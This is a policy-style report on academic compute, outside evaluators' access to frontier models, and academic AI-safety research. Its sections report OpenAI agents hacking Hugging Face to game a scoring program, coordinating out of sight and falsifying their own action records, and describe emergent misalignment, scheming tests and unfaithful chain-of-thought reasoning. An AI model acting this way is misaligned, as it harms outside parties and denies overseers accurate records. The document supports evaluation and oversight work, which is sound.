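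Answering many of the questions officials ask doesn't require training a frontier-scale model. A researcher with four GPUs or a modest API budget can measure how often a released chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, check whether a popular test has wrong answers in its key, or find out whether a few minutes of fine-tuning removes an open-weight model's safeguards. Mathematical theory and most research on how AI affects employment need hardly any hardware. For some questions, such as what happens inside a company's unreleased model, getting permission is a bigger obstacle than getting hardware.

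A professor who says that people can easily remove the safeguards from downloadable models may have removed them herself. If she says that larger models will never plan well, she is extrapolating from models she could afford to study or from other people's results.

### Whether more hardware brings more citations

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether hardware decides who does influential research. If it did, outside experts would be dropping out of the scientific conversation. They studied 5,889 papers about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract hardware details from the papers and surveyed 229 first authors about what they had actually used.

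The median paper used four GPUs. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more strongly with total computing power. Hao and colleagues also compared accepted and rejected papers at the one conference that publishes its rejections. The rejected papers used less hardware on average, but the two distributions were very similar. These results hardly support the claim in the study's introduction and conclusion that more GPUs are linked to a better chance of publication.

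The data are also incomplete, since only about one paper in six listed the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's answer for 140 papers, and in 46 per cent of them the author had used more GPUs than the paper listed. Authors had probably used some of the extra GPUs for experiments that they left out of the final version.

Chen and colleagues found an equally weak link between computing power and citations. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the reported computing power, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. Papers with ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentage points higher by citations, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. About 15 per cent of the papers with the most powerful hardware were among the most cited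 tenth, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

Academics can therefore still write influential papers with modest hardware. But both studies cover only papers that exist, so they miss experiments that researchers gave up on because they couldn't afford them. The compute divide could be blocking important research without weakening these correlations. Citations are also a poor guide to whether someone understands the newest models, because they measure attention from other researchers.

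### The age and size of the models scientists use

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied which models scientists use. They linked 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 to 522,248 papers that cite them. They then used a language model to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, as using the foundation model, adapting it or only mentioning it.

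In 2015, the average model that scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average new model. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in use. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists used in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights, while nearly three-quarters of the new ones had more. The models in use were also old, with an average age of 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry, the most up-to-date fields, and 6 years in physics. A 3.3-year-old model used in a linguistics paper published in 2025 would predate ChatGPT.

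This lag is probably less of a problem for outside AI experts than it looks. The study covers every science, and vision models made up 62 per cent of the use it found. A biologist who counts cells in photographs may be well served by a small image model from 2019. Publication delays also mean that the models are older by the time a paper appears. Trišović and colleagues suggest cost and technical difficulty as reasons for the lag, but they did not ask scientists why they chose their models.

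The results are more worrying for officials who consult scientists from other fields about AI. A physicist may have used AI for years and published several papers with it, but only with models far behind the current ones. Officials can ask such a scientist which models she has used and when they came out.

### Whether scarcity leads academics to better questions

Some people see an advantage in the compute divide. If academics can't compete at building models, they may turn to theory, measurement and criticism, which companies have less reason to pursue. Allen and Taufer, who want more support for poorer universities, say that academics have often responded to limited resources with creative ideas that others later scaled up.

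A shortage of computing power seems to keep academics away from pretraining. About three-quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected had a senior author at a university, and only 13 per cent of all the papers were mainly about pretraining, while 49 per cent studied how models behave when people run them and 36 per cent adapted existing models. The pretraining papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Chen and colleagues found that research on AI agents, programming and language modelling used the most powerful hardware, and that older subjects such as syntax used less powerful hardware.

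It is much less clear that a shortage of computing power turns academics into critics. Nearly half of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection proposed new algorithms, while 32 per cent were mainly empirical studies of existing models, and the different kinds of paper used similar amounts of hardware. Syntax research needs few GPUs, so a linguist with little hardware may have chosen it out of interest rather than necessity. Most academics also didn't seem to welcome the constraint. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their hardware at 3 out of 5 or lower, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they could.

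Efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Olmo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion weights. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many, but Olmo gets comparable results on several tests because its developers selected and cleaned its training data carefully. Training a model of Olmo's size on the text used for Pythia would still take four A100s more than two years.

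Universities wrote more of the 100 most cited AI papers than any other type of institution in every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies wrote 19 of the top 100 from 2022 but only 6 from 2024. Companies may have published less of their best research, so these figures don't necessarily show that academics are doing better work.

A better test would follow researchers who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant of computing time. If the winners moved into pretraining while the others carried on measuring and criticising, scarcity of computing power would be the likely cause.

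### Public computing programmes

Someone could run that test on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time, data and models from government and private partners. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, but that figure doesn't measure how much computing power each received.

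In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). It pays for coordination and support rather than chips, so it isn't really comparable to the almost $200 million of computing that Google's Gemini Ultra model needed in 2023. Much of the hardware has to come from partners, which include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). A professor who uses NAIRR to check a company's claims may therefore depend on that company, or on its main supplier, for the resources to do so.

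Shared computers also tend to benefit universities that are already strong. Researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Research budgets are becoming less equal too. In the latest annual survey of computing departments that award PhDs, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. If this continues, the outside experts who can run large experiments will come from a small group of similar departments, and a government that consults several of them may hear much the same view from each.

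Switzerland has gone further for its size. By late 2024 its national supercomputing centre had more than 10,000 H100s for academics. By the same rough arithmetic, academics could use them to train the trillion-weight model on Pythia's text in about four days, or on 15 trillion tokens in about six months. These estimates assume that the chips work together perfectly and that no other project needs them, and they leave out the failed runs and later training that a company pays for. Still, a rich country could afford to give its universities a machine big enough to train a very large model, provided that a single project could use most of it.

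### Researchers who move to companies

The gap in computing power also affects who remains available as an outside expert. Most new AI PhDs were already joining companies by 2020, and Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that access to computing power was part of the reason. A student who wants to learn how to train a frontier model has to join a company that trains them. Professors leave too, and Stanford HAI reported that the net flow of talent from American universities to companies had doubled in recent years.

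Higher pay may also explain why researchers leave. According to the same 2024 brief, the average salary of an American computer science professor was $113,000, while total pay for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta was $335,000. More GPUs at universities would remove only one reason to leave, and these figures don't show how many researchers would stay. Many of the researchers most interested in training very large models leave, so universities lose some of the people best able to advise governments about those models.

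## What access outside researchers get to frontier models

A professor needs a company's permission to examine a model it keeps private, however many GPUs she has. Companies have mostly given that permission to a few specialist organisations. In 2023 the AI governance researchers Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager found that scientists were dropping projects because they couldn't get the access they needed. Even the specialists had little access at the time. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but it seems to have had no special access in the following year, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from May 2024. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives a more positive account, in which the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

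### From a ChatGPT account to the company's files

An outside expert who has tested a model may have chatted with it for an afternoon or read its training records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to models into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access also gives the evaluator a partial view of what happens inside the network, or lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access gives the evaluator access to the whole network.

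The public product gives researchers the least access. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can see what it tells a person who describes chest pains. OpenAI offers free ChatGPT accounts to up to 200,000 academics, which can help a historian working with old letters, but someone who studies AI safety can inspect no more with one than any other subscriber can.

API access, which anyone can pay for, suits questions that need many repetitions, such as whether a model gives worse medical advice to patients who write in poor English. But if a model doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a customer can't tell whether it is unable to or has been trained to refuse. Evaluators therefore ask companies to switch off the safety filters and supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

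Fine-tuning lets researchers change a model and see how its behavior changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* suggests training the model on invented documents about a new law, under which a model that hacks an outside company is investigated and possibly deleted. Researchers could then see whether it still attacked. Customers can fine-tune some commercial models, such as GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the main model in the attack.

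Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought, and companies usually hide the full version from customers. An evaluator who can read it is better able to tell whether a model failed a test because the task was too hard or because the model deliberately underperformed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the non-profit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

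Researchers with access to a model's internal parameters and calculations don't have to rely on what it writes. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question where "yes" would be dangerous, a customer who asks a thousand times will probably never see that answer. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible next word can read that chance directly. With deeper access, researchers can look for signs that a model internally represents a statement as false while making it. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model. OpenAI has an agreement covering its internal models with Goodfire, a firm that specialises in analysing neural networks from the inside.

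Researchers can use training checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, to find when an unwanted behavior appeared and whether the training rewarded it. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints and other recent models. The assessment found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

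With access to company records and staff, outside researchers can answer questions about the company itself, such as whether it left awkward evidence out of a public report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a draft internal review and five passages it had cut from the public version of its risk report, and answered more than two dozen questions.

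### What European rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. That may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't explain what each requires. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to match these three standards.

| Level | Access to the model | What the company reveals about training data, for example | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
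|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Which topics it excluded | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | How much of the data could help someone do harm | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | A detailed breakdown, with some ability to search the data | "More innovative" | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

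The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change over time. Their scheme is helpful because it separates access to a model's internals from other kinds of access and information, which people tend to confuse. An evaluator can have the raw reasoning, a helpful-only version and several training checkpoints and still have only black-box access, because she sees only text. A company could also give access to a model's internals but refuse to discuss its training data.

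Evaluators need time too. The Code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat tests that went wrong. When a company announces that outside evaluators found no dangerous ability, officials should ask how long the evaluators had. During longer tests, though, the company may keep changing the model while the evaluators study an old version.

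### What OpenAI's records showed about the Hugging Face attack

Investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face, because the damage there could not reveal the reason. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also a non-profit, joined them on contract.

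OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work, and this led to the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

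Agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments the group could learn from. One acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also practised falsifying the records of their own actions. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the ones the team found were small tests and easy to spot.

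The main model in the attack was internal, so a professor couldn't have discovered any of this by questioning a released model. Even METR couldn't question the internal model, because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

Investigators can also draw wrong conclusions when they see only part of the record. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought the recurring word "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, with about a thousand more transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

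Even then the investigation was limited. The team spent only six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company to investigate seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded. The transcripts were so long that AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. Other agents running on the same model had taken part in the unauthorised activity, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading. Their account of what the agents did is still much better evidence than anyone could have gathered from outside, but officials can't use it to judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

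### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, using its systems and talking to its staff, but is employed elsewhere. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised such evaluators "employee-like access".

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove information in narrow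 categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has described a middle level of access, at which evaluators see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval.

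OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' tasks, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff | Two reports, subject to removal of confidential information |
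| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to removal of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Selected unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
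| Goodfire | Faults that arise during training | Model internals and training runs | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first project lasts six weeks, with a longer one planned for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let it test the company's monitoring as well.

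This is far more than most professors can see, but less than an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system its staff use. It also quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the agreements, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Checking this is one of the best reasons to put an outsider inside a company.

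### Why universities rarely do this work

None of these evaluators is a university, although a good computer science department seems to have much of what Anthropic looks for. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company wants evaluators who know how a test can fail, for instance because a model only pretends to behave well, and who don't depend on Anthropic for money. It also thinks they need deep access and the freedom to publish.

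Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle for universities than lack of expertise. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Under those rules, a doctoral student might be unable to show her data to her supervisor or put it in her thesis.

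Specialists can also start quickly. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and the team was on site that evening. Few professors could drop their teaching at short notice, and a student who spent months building tests for one company's systems might have nothing to publish if the company changed its mind. Cost alone need not exclude universities, since OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use for the investigation.

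Academics could still take part through evaluators or government institutes. An evaluator can bring in an outside specialist for a single investigation, as METR did with Greenblatt, and a professor on leave could be hired the same way. Among government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). For now, officials who want an outsider's view of an unreleased model will usually do better to ask an evaluator than a professor.

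### Why companies limit access

Companies have real security reasons to be cautious about outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental leaks and access that continues after the work ends. Google supported the research, and staff from frontier companies took part in its workshops, but the risks are plausible. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Notes on how to get past a safety filter would also be valuable to criminals.

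Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally pass ideas between them, which is the reason Anthropic gives for withholding the architecture of its models. Outside tests can also cause problems, especially when the company has lowered a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of a test.

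Other industries already manage similar risks. A company can have evaluators work in its offices, give them accounts that expire, and let them study a model's internals through an API that keeps the weights on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks, though they take up staff time. A company may also be tempted to call embarrassment a security risk, but these measures do less to prevent it.

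### What evaluators give up in return

AI companies choose their evaluators and often control much of what those evaluators see. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and decides which OpenAI staff the team can talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo, one of its assessors, on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to add people to the list, but an employee with a complaint may not want the company to know they have made one.

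The other main dispute is over publication. Unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

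Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers at least know that something is missing. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning in the public report, while the private version had over a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases.

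Evaluators also depend on companies inviting them back. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Goodfire's position is more unusual, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

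An embedded evaluator therefore has much of an insider's knowledge but may also pick up some of the company's bias. The bias is probably smaller than an employee's, because METR's staff don't profit when Anthropic sells more. It could still matter in close decisions, such as whether to call an incident serious or merely unexpected.

RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it accepts that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners, who answer to a regulator.

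## What academics have found with open-weight and public models

Few professors will work inside OpenAI as embedded evaluators, but any of them can download a model or pay to use one. Research on these models can teach companies more than people who put access first would expect. In 2025, outsiders made one of the most surprising findings in AI safety using a commercial model that customers could fine-tune, and OpenAI's own researchers then set out to explain it. It is less clear whether what outsiders learn from the models they can get is also true of the newest ones.

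### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that it said it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

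Schreiber and Goldstein later got a similar result with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. They had two fine-tuned versions each complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed it. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The second control matters more because its code was also insecure. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant in the training examples slipping flaws into people's programs without telling them.

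The experiment needed no special access, and the effect was also strong in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which anyone can download. But the discovery was only partly academic. Some of Betley's co-authors were at universities, but he works for Truthful AI, a small non-profit. The training examples came from a dataset that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published in 2024.

The headline figure, that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, was also too high. According to Schreiber and Goldstein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The effect is still real. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with 240 new prompts, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage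 points on those prompts and by 23.1 points on a test of deception.

### OpenAI's explanation

Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and seven colleagues at OpenAI had studied the effect in the company's own GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that it wasn't limited to code. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned each time. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

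Outsiders could have done that much, but they could not have repeated the experiment on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which lacked the usual safety training. This version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so safety training had neither caused the problem nor prevented it. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, and its private reasoning sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy persona".

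To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity inside a model into many features. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as sarcasm. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 that had become most active out of 2.1 million. Then they strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether the model would start to misbehave, and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour would stop.

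Ten features passed both tests. In ordinary text, the strongest was most active when morally dubious characters were speaking, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad code strengthens the malicious ones, since they would write such code, so the model also adopts their other habits.

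Training the model on fewer than 150 examples of secure code cut its misalignment from well over 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which ordinary tests still detected nothing wrong. A company could use the feature as an early warning. Wang and colleagues admit that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

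Outsiders were also working to explain the effect, at the same time as insiders. Wang and colleagues cite two concurrent studies that used open-weight models. Turner and colleagues produced the effect in small models, including one with 14 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. Soligo and colleagues looked for its cause inside the network. Researchers needed inside access to explain what had happened in GPT-4o, but they could study the effect without it.

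### A challenge from Chicago

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of Chicago, dispute OpenAI's explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which training on some examples changes a model's answers to similar ones. They used six open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the training examples. Then they fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 score how evil the answers were.

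Prompts that had been closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure slightly overstates the relationship because it comes from whichever layer of each network gave the best result, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

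When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training examples but kept the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. When they instructed models to play an evil character, changing the format made no difference to how evil the answers were. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona.

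That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A written instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, while fine-tuning might strengthen an evil character that appears mainly in situations resembling the training data. Both explanations could then be partly right. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account with evidence that something like a persona can be found in a model before fine-tuning.

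Li and colleagues have shown that a university group can challenge a company's account of its own model with serious evidence. But their method requires data on the model's internal activity, which OpenAI doesn't release for GPT-4o, so only someone at OpenAI could use it to settle the argument for that model.

### Whether a model's written reasoning gives its real reasons

Companies and evaluators increasingly read a model's chain of thought to check for bad intentions, which works only if the text reflects what drives the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin of New York University and colleagues found that it often didn't. They added misleading cues to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models tended to follow the cue and leave it out of their explanations. Turpin's team needed only ordinary access to the models, but two of its four members were also affiliated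 with Anthropic.

In a 2025 follow-up by Anthropic, summarised in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the hints mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

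Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the company DeepNeuro AI tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models from nine developers. He collected 41,832 answers to 498 questions and looked at the 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In these cases, individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Anthropic's figure of 25 per cent therefore doesn't hold for reasoning models in general.

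The percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the text. In Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models acknowledged hints that a professor favoured a certain answer more openly than any other kind, mentioning the professor in both the reasoning and the final answer in 58.8 per cent of cases. In *Lie to Me*, the same kind of hint was among the least acknowledged, at 53.9 per cent. The most likely reason is that mentioning the professor is easier than acknowledging his influence. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

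The companion paper reports a more robust result that matters to anyone who monitors models. More than half of the influenced answers gave no sign of the hint in the final text, and 11.8 per cent gave none in the reasoning either. Young thinks models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer misses most of the evidence that the hint influenced it. Young could do this research because open-weight models show their full reasoning.

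### AI agents that attempted academic research

Outsiders can also test what companies claim about their models. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes its testing, doesn't mention this. They ran a different kind of test, which needed only paid access to released models.

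The research questions came from two unpublished papers by human scientists, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles its training data. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs to write its own paper on each question. Scientists who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

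They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the scientists' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

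The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. So the study gives some support both to the company researchers who see AI taking over large parts of research projects and to the academics who doubt that it can choose a good direction.

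Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harder to please. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in much the same ways, so the choice of model or software probably didn't cause the poor results. But newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, were already available when the paper came out in August, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

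The project shows how blurred the line between academics and other outsiders has become. Princeton researchers led it, but six of the 24 authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, including two who had written one of the original papers.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Kirgis and colleagues could use one of the best models on sale, but much of the other research depends on open-weight models. The table shows what a scientist would need in order to repeat each experiment on a leading closed model.

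| Study | What it requires | Can an ordinary customer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning | For some models |
| Wang and colleagues | Internal activity, and a helpful-only version for some tests | No |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning and internal activity | No |
| Young | Full written reasoning | Usually not |
| Kirgis and colleagues | API access and a few thousand dollars | Yes |

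The usual measure of what outsiders miss by studying open-weight models is how long those models take to catch up with the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag was four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

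Open-weight models are probably more than four months behind. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up even if it scores somewhat lower, as long as the difference could be due to chance. If the model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, though it warns that some private testers may run open-weight models through services that degrade them, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

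The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking skills, and one of about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

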